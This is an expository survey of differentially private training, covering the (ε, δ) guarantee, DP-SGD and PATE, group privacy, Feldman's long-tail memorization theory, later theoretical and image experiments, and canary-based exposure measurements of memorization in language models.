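# What differentially private training does to memorization, generalization and rare knowledge

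## What differential privacy promises and how private training works

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from a dataset changes the probability of any outcome of a computation by only a bounded amount. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined it in 2006 for databases of personal information. A hospital could publish its average bill, for example, without exposing what any one patient paid. Machine-learning researchers later applied the guarantee to neural networks, where the computation is the whole training run and the outcome is the finished model. They did so because ordinary training leaves traces of individual records in a model, sometimes so clear that the model can repeat a passage of its training text word for word.

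Private training has to be insensitive to any single record, which limits what a model can learn about something the data mention only once or twice. Sinha and McKenna (2025) gave a rough description of this limit in *VaultGemma*, when Google released the privately trained language model of that name. The model essentially lacks a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The guarantee doesn't distinguish between somebody's phone number and a true and useful detail about an obscure disease, so either could be lost. The range between one sequence and many is wide, and what happens within it bears on two questions in AI safety. One is whether private training could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with biological weapons. The other is whether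 private training makes a model's behavior easier or harder to audit.

### The guarantee

Take a randomized training algorithm M and two *neighboring* datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one contains a single record the other lacks. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions, since D and D′ can swap places. S can be any property of the finished model, such as completing a given sentence with a particular phone number, so the bound covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet.

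Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ. The factor e^ε is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Its practical effect depends on how likely the outcome was without the record. If an attacker starts from even odds that a certain record was in the data, then, leaving δ aside, the strongest evidence the guarantee allows raises the attacker's confidence to about 88% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it raises it to 99.97%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. If the attacker instead wants a nine-digit number that a model trained without the record would produce one time in a billion, the chance that the model produces it stays below about three in a million even at ε = 8.

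So a given ε can offer almost no protection against a yes-or-no question and still protect strongly against the reconstruction of a long secret. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, uses the same contrast to explain why reconstruction attacks often do badly even at values of ε with weak formal guarantees. The guide calls ε ≤ 1 strong, ε ≤ 10 reasonable and anything higher weak, but acknowledges that the middle tier might seem dubious (at ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,026). *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that there is now enough guidance on choosing ε that critics should stop treating the choice as a defect of the method. That may be right for someone deploying a system, but for someone reading an experiment, it is more useful to ask how much protection the reported ε guarantees against the particular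 outcome at stake.

Delta (δ) is a small additive slack in the privacy guarantee. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets it as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publication of the entire dataset. An algorithm that leaked each record with probability δ could still satisfy the definition, so the usual advice is to set δ well below one divided by the number of records. With the Gaussian noise used in private training, the bound loosens gradually instead of failing all at once.

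The formula doesn't specify what counts as one record. This choice, called the *privacy unit*, can matter as much as ε. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) contrasts protecting one text record with protecting all the text belonging to one user. Language-model training often protects a fixed-length run of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead, because that is what one row of a training batch contains. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the row length, normally a matter of performance, then changes what the guarantee means. A guarantee of ε = 2 for 32 tokens is much weaker than the same guarantee for 128 tokens or a whole document. Similarly, a guarantee for each email does not cover an address that appears in thirty of them.

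A smaller source of confusion is that researchers define "neighboring" differently. Some call two datasets neighbors if one record is replaced, rather than added or removed. Under that definition, the same ε gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong.

Private training relies on two further properties. The first, *composition*, means that several private computations on the same data are still private together, though with a weaker overall guarantee. The second, *post-processing*, means that nothing anyone does with the output alone can weaken the guarantee, so it still holds if an attacker prompts the model a million times or inspects its weights.

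### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Ordinary training proceeds by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for the batch: a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the opposite way. A single odd example can have an enormous gradient, so nothing limits its influence. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the version that became standard, DP-SGD. One step goes as follows:

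1. Draw a batch by including each example independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip it: if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C. In symbols, replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

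After clipping, no example can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise is meant to hide a shift of that size. σ is the *noise multiplier*. Dividing it by the batch size gives the *noise-batch ratio*, which measures how much noise remains in the averaged update. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences, so the model's ratio was a little over one in a million.

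Suppose C = 1 and σ = 4. Clipping leaves a common example's gradient of length 0.8 unchanged. The model predicts a rare example badly, so its gradient has length 10, and clipping reduces it to 1. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4, so nobody looking at the update could tell with any confidence whether the rare example was in the batch. If 500 examples in the batch all have clipped gradients of length 1 in that direction, they sum to 500, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 4.

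Over a long run, the rare example's small push recurs, but the noise accumulates too. In 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, the example enters about 100 batches, so its total push is at most about 100, even if its gradient points the same way every time. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 4 × 100 = 400, so the example's push is still at most about a quarter of the noise. The 500 agreeing examples would reach 50,000. This calculation is greatly simplified, because real gradients change direction and shrink as the model learns, and related texts agree only in part. Still, repetition across many records can overcome the noise, while repeated passes over one record use up a privacy budget that is fixed in advance.

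Calculating that budget is called *privacy accounting*. Adding up the ε of every step gives a total far too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under D and under D′. They also included the effect of random sampling, which lowers the total because any given record misses most batches. For the settings in the example above (σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps) and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

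A reported ε is a proven upper bound on leakage, so a tighter analysis can lower it without any change to the model. The standard analysis also assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, which few real attackers do. However, one common error can make the reported ε too low. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, numerous papers computed ε as if each example entered a batch independently, but trained on shuffled batches of fixed size, for which that calculation is technically incorrect.

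The main alternative to DP-SGD is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which adds noise to votes instead of gradients. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed splitting the sensitive data into shards and training a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabeled examples, the algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each record is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. The student reached 98.00% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 2.04, where DP-SGD had reached 97% at ε = 8. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy by giving the student no answer when the teachers lack a consensus, since such answers use the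 most privacy budget and are the least likely to be right. This likely puts rare cases at a disadvantage, because if only a few teachers have trained on a certain kind of example, there may be no consensus about it and the student would receive no label.

### Records, groups and facts

The definition covers one record. For something that appears in k records, the guarantee weakens in a way that anyone can derive by removing the records one at a time and applying the inequality k times. The result is *group privacy*: an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record implies a guarantee of

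(kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)

for any k records together. At ε = 2, the factor for three records is already e⁶, or about 403, and for five it is 22,026. The second term grows faster still. Starting from ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new δ passes 1 at k = 12, and a guarantee with δ above 1 rules out nothing. To keep a usable δ for groups of twenty, Ponomareva and colleagues have to start their example at δ = 10⁻²⁴, and they still end up with ε = 40.

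This formula holds for any private algorithm, but it overstates the privacy loss of DP-SGD. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to compute the exact group guarantee. In one ordinary configuration, widely used software had reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, only because the generic conversion was numerically unstable. The exact calculation avoids this problem, though its ε still grows at least in proportion to k.

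When the formula gives no useful guarantee for twelve records, differential privacy no longer rules out the model learning what they share, but that doesn't mean the model will learn it. Whether it does depends on how closely the twelve gradients agree, how large the noise is and how long training lasts, and has to be tested by experiment.

DP also limits the influence of records regardless of their content, so it does not protect facts or topics as such. In the standard illustration, given by Vadhan, a private study may reveal that smoking goes with lung cancer, and anyone who knows that you smoke can then infer something about your health. The study would have found the same thing without you, so by the definition your privacy is intact. DP is meant to permit such discoveries. Similarly, a privately trained model can learn a subject that ten thousand documents discuss, because removing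 any one of them changes almost nothing. Protecting a fact itself would require defining the privacy unit as every record that bears on it, and therefore knowing in advance which records those are.

### What researchers mean by memorization

Studies of "memorization" under private training measure at least three different things, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

The *label memorization* of a training example is the probability that the model predicts it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was left out. In their survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) trace this definition to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero because the model gets it right either way. An odd photograph that the model gets right 90% of the time after training on it, and 20% of the time otherwise,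 scores 0.7. DP limits this quantity directly. If the model would get an example right 1% of the time without training on it, then at ε = 2 training on it can raise that to at most about 7.4%, plus δ.

*Verbatim memorization* is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text, exactly or nearly so, when given its beginning. A typical test supplies 50 tokens and checks the next 50. The test does not compare the model with one that never saw the passage, so its results for repeated text can differ greatly from those of the leave-one-out measure. A model with a strong privacy guarantee for each file may still reproduce, word for word, a software license that occurs in thousands of files. By the leave-one-out measure, no single copy counts as memorized, because deleting it would change nothing. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that ignoring duplicates in this way is an advantage when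 the concern is rare data, but it would not reassure a copyright holder.

*Membership inference* is an attack that uses a model's behavior, such as an unusually low error on a record, to guess whether that record was in the training data. It doesn't require the model to reproduce the record, so it can succeed on records that no prompt would ever extract. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, whereas ε limits every attack, including those not yet invented. The leakage that ε permits is often much larger than the leakage that known attacks achieve, and experiments alone cannot show how much of that gap is real safety.

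None of the three is the same as overfitting, which is the gap between a model's average error on its training data and on new data. An average cannot show which examples a model has memorized. Usynin and colleagues also cite evidence that memorizing particular examples can improve performance on new ones.

That last finding makes sense given how real data are distributed. Many datasets have a *long tail* of examples or facts whose kinds are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A collection of animal photographs might hold thousands of ordinary dogs and only one or two pictures each of hundreds of unusual breeds. A model may be able to recognize another dog of such a breed only if it has memorized a picture from the training set. But a useful rare example and a mislabeled one look statistically alike during training, and DP-SGD applies the same clipping limit and noise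 to both. Feldman's long-tail theory holds that close-to-optimal accuracy on this kind of data requires memorizing the rare examples, which a strong privacy guarantee restricts.

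## What theory proves about privacy, memorization and rare cases

### How far privacy limits the memorization of one label

How strictly a privacy guarantee limits memorization depends on how easy the right answer is to guess. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved this for labels, starting from an exact version of the leave-one-out definition. Take a dataset S in which example i has the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ, and write S∖i for the same dataset without that example. If h is the model that a training algorithm A produces, the label memorization of example i is

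mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S∖i)].

The probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and any added noise.

Now suppose that nothing else in the dataset helps to predict yᵢ. We can treat the label as a random draw from the possible labels, the likeliest of which has probability p. A model trained on S∖i has no information about the draw, so whatever it predicts will match yᵢ with probability at most p. Putting the example back can multiply this probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ. A private model therefore reproduces the label with probability at most

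e^ε · p + δ.

The proof needs very little privacy. It works even for an algorithm that protects only the labels, leaves the inputs exposed, and releases a single prediction instead of a whole model. Anything with the full guarantee obeys the same limit. Leaving δ aside, the limit comes to:

| Equally likely answers | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | Limit vanishes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a class label) | 0.27 | 0.74 | none | ε ≈ 2.3 |
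| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0074 | none | ε ≈ 6.9 |
| 10 billion (a ten-digit number) | 3 in 10 billion | 7 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million | ε ≈ 23 |

"None" means that the formula gives a number above 1, which happens once ε exceeds ln(1/p). At ε = 8, it gives about 298 for ten classes and 2.98 for a thousand possible answers. A class label therefore has practically no more protection at this ε than the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a ten-digit number in a single record is still well protected.

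Repetition weakens the limit quickly, by group privacy. With a thousand possible answers and ε = 2, the limit is 0.7% for one record and about 40% for three, and there is no limit for four.

### Why accurate learning can require memorization

A limit on memorization only matters for accuracy if memorization is useful, and Feldman's main result concerns when it is. The argument goes like this:

1. The data are a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. The algorithm doesn't have their frequencies in advance.
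2. It can't predict the label of a subpopulation well until it has seen at least one example from it.
3. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations turn up exactly once. Call their examples *singletons*.
4. If a singleton's subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, new data will probably contain more examples like it. Memorizing its label improves accuracy on all of them, which is worth about 1/n in overall accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorizing the singleton is worth almost nothing.
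5. One example carries no information about which of these cases applies. An algorithm that skips the useless outliers will skip useful examples too, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

Feldman's two-label example shows how much step 5 matters. Half of the data come from subpopulations with frequency 1/n, and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n². An algorithm given the true frequencies could ignore every example from the rarer subpopulations and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. Without those frequencies, an algorithm that fits only half of its dataset is more than 13 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one.

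To get a general formula, let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The expected frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing the subpopulation exactly once, so τ₁ averages the frequencies, giving most weight to those most likely to produce singletons. Feldman proves that an algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons it gets wrong.

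The standard example of a long tail is a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, each singleton that the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A model that guesses among ten classes gets a tenth of them right, which reduces the drop to about 7 points. This is in addition to an error of about 15% that no algorithm could avoid. With two classes, guessing is right half the time and the drop is about 4 points.

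Together, the two results imply that privacy forces a ten-class model with ε = 1 to get at least 73% of the singletons wrong, a loss of nearly 6 points. At ε = 2, it must get at least 26% wrong, a loss of about 2 points. Above ε ≈ 2.3, the proven loss is zero. So the long-tail theorem can't by itself explain why a ten-class image model trained at ε = 8 does badly on unusual images. Explaining that requires looking at what clipping and noise do during training.

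The theorem also depends on two features of the data. First, some of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around that value, ignoring singletons adds almost nothing to the error, however many there are. Second, the labels of rare subpopulations must be hard to predict from the rest of the data. The numerical examples assume they are completely unpredictable, which is surely too pessimistic for photographs, where an unfamiliar breed of dog still looks like a dog. The assumption seems more realistic for arbitrary facts, such as the year a minor composer died.

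Wrong labels don't change the conclusion much. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is still to memorize it, even though some memorized labels may be wrong. But when a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, memorizing its label can only do harm, because the model can learn the right label from those neighbors.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers fail to distinguish between rare classes, atypical examples of common classes, and noise. They want training methods that keep the atypical examples and suppress the noise. But Feldman's argument implies that when an example occurs only once, the dataset alone doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is atypical or noise. Telling them apart would require outside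 information, such as a second human label or a model trained on public data.

### Why smaller groups pay more

How much limiting memorization increases error depends on how many examples a group has and how varied they are, so the increase can differ between groups in the same dataset. Feldman works through a case with ten classes and a Zipf distribution, in which no label's memorization can exceed 0.5. In this case, the limit increases error as much as label privacy with ε = ln 6, or about 1.8.

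Suppose a training set of 60,000 examples contains two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations. The larger group has 50,000 examples and the smaller has 10,000. Without privacy, even the best algorithm would get 1.8% of new cases wrong in the larger group and 11.3% in the smaller. Limiting memorization adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller. The same privacy guarantee therefore adds more than twice as much error for the group that already had the higher error rate.

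How much a group loses depends on its variety as well as its size. A group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 points, twice as much as an equally large group with less variety. Feldman offers the theory as an explanation for the unequal losses that other researchers had measured in private models.

### Testing the theory on images

The theory rests on an abstract model of data, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for its effects in real image datasets. Measuring memorization directly means retraining repeatedly with each example left out, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data and, for each example, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a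 large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorized examples helped test accuracy modestly more than average ones did. That fits the theory, which predicts that some memorized examples are useful and others are worthless. Feldman and Zhang found that the images with high scores included atypical pictures as well as ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

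More specifically, the theory predicts that single training examples should matter a great deal for single test examples. Feldman and Zhang tested this with the same set of models by measuring how much seeing one training image changed accuracy on each test image. They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the model memorized the training image and seeing it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. In CIFAR-100, the pairs involved 8.9% of all test images, and most of these test images depended on just one training image.

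Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 reduced test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of this drop came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. One would expect this if memorizing a rare image mainly helps a model classify very similar images.

Pairs with an influence above 40 points were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, an artifact of how people collected the datasets. More than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. The small effect in MNIST makes sense because the dataset has thousands of examples of each digit and little variety.

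The experiment supports the claim that memorization helps accuracy, but it doesn't show how much memorization DP-SGD would remove, because none of these models had any privacy protection. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, 38 examples had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. This suggests that most of the memorization happens in the layers that turn an image into an internal representation.

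### Good generalization with poor accuracy

In other theoretical work, privacy looks like an advantage for learning. A private model can't perform much better on its training data than on new data. Researchers often describe this as DP implying generalization, where "generalization" means a small gap between training and test accuracy.

A simple version follows from Feldman's definition. Averaged over random datasets, the mean memorization score of the training examples equals the gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible correction. DP limits each score, so it limits the gap. Let a be the probability that the model gets an example right after training on it, and b the probability without it. With δ = 0, the guarantee requires both a ≤ e^ε·b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε·(1 − a), and the largest difference that satisfies both is

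a − b = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

This limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 76 points at ε = 2. At ε = 8 it is 99.9 points, which is almost no restriction. The same reasoning covers any yes-or-no property of the model's behavior on an example, not only whether its answer is right.

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved a stronger theorem, which holds with high probability instead of on average. It covers any algorithm that inspects a dataset and then chooses a statistic to report, such as the error rate of a model it trained on that data. If the choice is differentially private and the dataset is large enough, the statistic's value on the dataset is close to its value in the population, with an error that shrinks as ε does. Bassily and colleagues improved the bounds in 2016 and extended them to more kinds of statistic, and Jung and colleagues found a simpler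 proof with better constants in 2020.

None of these theorems guarantees that the model is accurate. An algorithm that ignores its data and always answers "cat" is perfectly private, with ε = 0. Its accuracy will be equally poor on training data and new data. Feldman notes that private image models had a remarkably small gap between training and test error but were much less accurate than ordinary ones. The private model that Papernot and colleagues trained on handwritten digits reached 98% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy. The difference was larger on photographs of house numbers, at 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without.

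Feldman attributes the small gaps to the generalization theorems. The theorems can be only part of the explanation at the values of ε that people use, because the formula above still allows a gap of 76 points at ε = 2. The small gaps probably come more from clipping and noise, or from noisy voting in Papernot's models, than from the formal guarantee.

Even the best possible algorithm can have a large gap. In the ten-class Zipf example, it fits every training label and gets about 15% of new cases wrong, a gap of about 15 points. Closing that gap by preventing memorization would make its predictions worse.

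### When irrelevant details have to be memorized

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) showed that accurate learning can require storing not only a rare example's label but almost everything about the example, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, each example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a few positions, and coin flips decide the others. The task is to name the cluster of a new string. With many examples of a cluster, an algorithm could find the fixed positions by checking where the strings agree, and discard the rest. With one example, it can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to keep nearly the whole string and look for new strings that resemble it.

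Another problem is a simplified form of next-word prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of bits, and a training example is a (possibly noisy) beginning of that string, cut off at a random point. The model may be tested on the bit at any position, so if it has seen only one example from a subpopulation, it must retain that whole example to predict as accurately as possible.

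Brown and colleagues proved that for such problems, any learning algorithm close to the best achievable accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the entire dataset, whatever type of model it uses. This information is about the particular sample, beyond anything about the underlying distribution. For the next-bit problem, they proved the stronger result that as accuracy approaches the optimum, the model must contain essentially all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

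They also tested whether an attacker could extract the information. They trained simple classifiers on 500 synthetic strings of 1,000 bits, then let an attacker who knew a cluster's label query the model. By changing one bit at a time to raise the model's confidence in that label, the attacker recovered every bit of the singletons from a logistic regression. A slightly different attack recovered about 98% of the bits from a small neural network. In one training run, the network had already stored nearly 90% of the singletons' bits when it still misclassified almost every new string from their clusters.

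Memorization conflicts with privacy much more here than it does for labels. A rough calculation with δ = 0 shows why. Removing all n records one by one changes the probability of any given model by a factor of at most e^(nε), so the model can hold at most about 1.44ε bits of information per record. That is about 3 bits at ε = 2 and 12 bits at ε = 8. In the next-bit problem with strings of 1,000 bits, a nearly optimal model needs about 500 bits for each singleton, and more than a third of the records can be singletons. So even at ε = 8, where privacy no longer limits the memorization of class labels, a private algorithm can't come close to the best accuracy on this problem. Brown and colleagues point out that the details it would need to memorize, those of unique records from small groups, are also the most likely to be sensitive.

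Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which isn't true of language, where knowledge about one subject often helps with another. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without that assumption.

More data also reduces the need to memorize. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly this need falls as n, the number of examples an algorithm has of a cluster, grows. For clusters that follow a bell curve in d dimensions, the necessary memorization is proportional to d/n, at least until n reaches about the square root of d, so ten examples reduce it roughly tenfold. For the bit-string clusters of Brown and colleagues, it falls as d/4ⁿ, so each further example cuts it to about a quarter. Simple algorithms come close to these minimums.

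These rates are relevant when a pattern appears in more than one record but not many, where privacy guarantees weaken but learning isn't assured. They suggest that no single number of repetitions makes a pattern learnable without memorization. The number depends on how easy it is to tell from the examples what they have in common.

Theory on language generation likewise suggests that more data can sometimes offset the effect of privacy. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an abstract game in which an algorithm sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. They found that whenever the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, a private algorithm can succeed, as a non-private one can, but it may need many more examples. For some collections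 of k languages, one example is enough without privacy, while a private algorithm that must succeed by a fixed deadline needs a number of examples proportional to k/ε.

Identifying the language is harder than generating strings from it. If one candidate language is contained in another, no private algorithm can reliably tell which one its input comes from, because an adversary can choose when the distinguishing strings appear. This obstacle disappears when the strings arrive at random. The positive results on generation don't contradict the results on singletons, because the game doesn't include rare facts that the algorithm needs to get right.

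### What clipping and noise do inside a small network

The results so far apply to any private algorithm, and several of them become weak at moderate values of ε. Two papers from 2026 instead follow DP-SGD step by step in a network small enough to analyze, which has one trainable layer and takes inputs made of two patches.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models each input as two patches. One contains a signal that is identical for every member of the class, and the other contains random noise whose distribution depends on the class. The noise differs between examples but still carries some information about the label, so a network that memorizes it can classify unusual inputs in which the signal is weak.

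Both parts of DP-SGD interfere with this. Clipping shrinks each update, and shrinks it more for classes with large signals or large noise patterns. The added Gaussian noise disturbs the alignment between the network's weights and the patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove separate upper bounds on the test error for all data and for long-tailed data. The privacy noise enters the long-tail bound with an extra factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The shared signal lies along a single direction, so only the noise in that direction disturbs it, while a class-specific pattern is spread over many directions and is disturbed by the noise in all of them.

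From this they conclude that private training harms long-tailed data more. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it compares two upper bounds. If the overall error is at most 10% and the long-tail error is at most 30%, the actual errors could be 9% and 5%. A proof would need a lower bound on the long-tail error that exceeds the upper bound on the overall error.

The definition of long-tailed data is also a little awkward. Zhang and colleagues train a network without privacy, select the inputs whose noise aligns best with its weights, and then evaluate the private network on those inputs. This favors the non-private network, because the selected inputs are ones where ordinary memorization worked well. The inputs also aren't singletons in Feldman's sense, since many examples of the class share the pattern. The privacy guarantee allows a network to learn such a pattern,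 so any failure to learn it is a weakness of DP-SGD.

Their experiments, all at ε = 8, show the expected ordering. On synthetic data with five classes and 1,000 dimensions, an ordinary network learned the shared signal and the class-specific patterns to a similar degree. In the private network, alignment with the patterns was far lower than alignment with the signal, and became negative. Private training still gave nearly optimal accuracy when the signal was strong, but accuracy fell sharply when the signal was weak, however informative the patterns were. An ordinary network could use the patterns to compensate for a weak signal.

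Nobody can exactly separate signal from noise in MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), so Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each contributed to the statistical variation of its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on images at the top and bottom of the ranking, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the most unusual ones. This is better evidence than the comparison of bounds. But the ranking is only a proxy for rarity, because it measures how far an image departs from its class, not how many similar images were in the training data.

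Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, use a similar network but give each class a common feature and a rare one. Their analysis centers on the *feature-to-noise ratio*, which is the strength of a feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to each update. In their upper bound on a group's test loss, the part due to privacy is inversely proportional to this ratio and to the group's share of the data. Halving either the group's share or the strength of its feature therefore doubles that part of the bound. Groups with larger gradients also lose more through clipping.

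Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, which Zhang and colleagues do not. This bound also has a privacy term that grows as the feature weakens or the group shrinks, so when that term is large enough, some of the harm is unavoidable in this model. But the lower bound falls with the square of the feature-to-noise ratio, while the upper bound falls only with the ratio itself, and both contain unspecified constants. The bounds therefore do not guarantee that, of any two groups, the one with the weaker feature or fewer examples has the higher loss.

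Their tests on real images used a stricter guarantee, ε = 3. Most of the digits that a private MNIST model got wrong were badly written. They also weakened the features by adding a border around each image and shrinking the result to the original size. With the largest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary model would probably also be less accurate on smaller objects, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the decline is due to privacy.

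Not all analyses of this kind find that private training does worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed that private gradient descent can generalize *better* than ordinary gradient descent, as long as the signal is not too weak compared with the noise in the data. Xu and Chen say that this result applies to data with very many dimensions, and theirs to data with a moderate number.

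The assumptions about what there is to memorize probably matter too. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier work as assuming ordinary Gaussian noise in the data, without the class-specific patterns in their own model. Memorizing Gaussian noise can't help with new examples, so a training method that suppresses this memorization may lose nothing and avoid some errors. In Zhang and colleagues' model, suppressing memorization removes useful information. Whether DP-SGD helps or harms a network's accuracy may therefore depend on how much of what the network would otherwise memorize is useful for new cases, which varies between datasets.

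## Experiments that plant known secrets in the training data

Random secrets let researchers study memorization without having to ask whether it is useful. Memorizing a random number doesn't help a network, though memorizing an unusual photograph might.

With natural text, memorization is hard to tell apart from good prediction. A language model may give "Mary had a little lamb" a high probability even if the line never occurred in its training data. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding a *canary* to the training data, a made-up secret drawn at random from a known set of possibilities. They then know its exact content, how often it occurs and how likely a blind guess is to be right. The remaining possibilities serve as a control group, because a model that has memorized nothing should, on average, give the canary the same probability as the others.

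### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). In one experiment they added a single sentence, "The random number is 281265017", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then compared the probability the model assigned to that sentence with the probability it assigned to the same sentence containing any other nine-digit number. The planted sentence, called a canary, ranked first among the billion possibilities and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

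The *exposure* of a canary turns its rank into a score:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank),

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. For a billion possibilities, log₂|R| is about 29.9, so a canary in first place has an exposure of about 30, the maximum. In thousandth place it would have about 20. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that an attacker with access to the model needs. If the model has memorized nothing, the canary's rank is random, and its exposure exceeds t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Half of such canaries score above 1, an eighth score above 3, and the average is about 1.4.

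High exposure doesn't mean that ordinary users would stumble on the secret. After "The random number is", the model's likeliest next digit was 0, not 2. But a search algorithm that explores the most promising beginnings first found the number in about 100,000 queries. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates come from a fitted curve, so they can exceed 30.)

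Training for too long doesn't explain this memorization. When Carlini and colleagues used a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the error on new text was lowest. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no significant effect on exposure.

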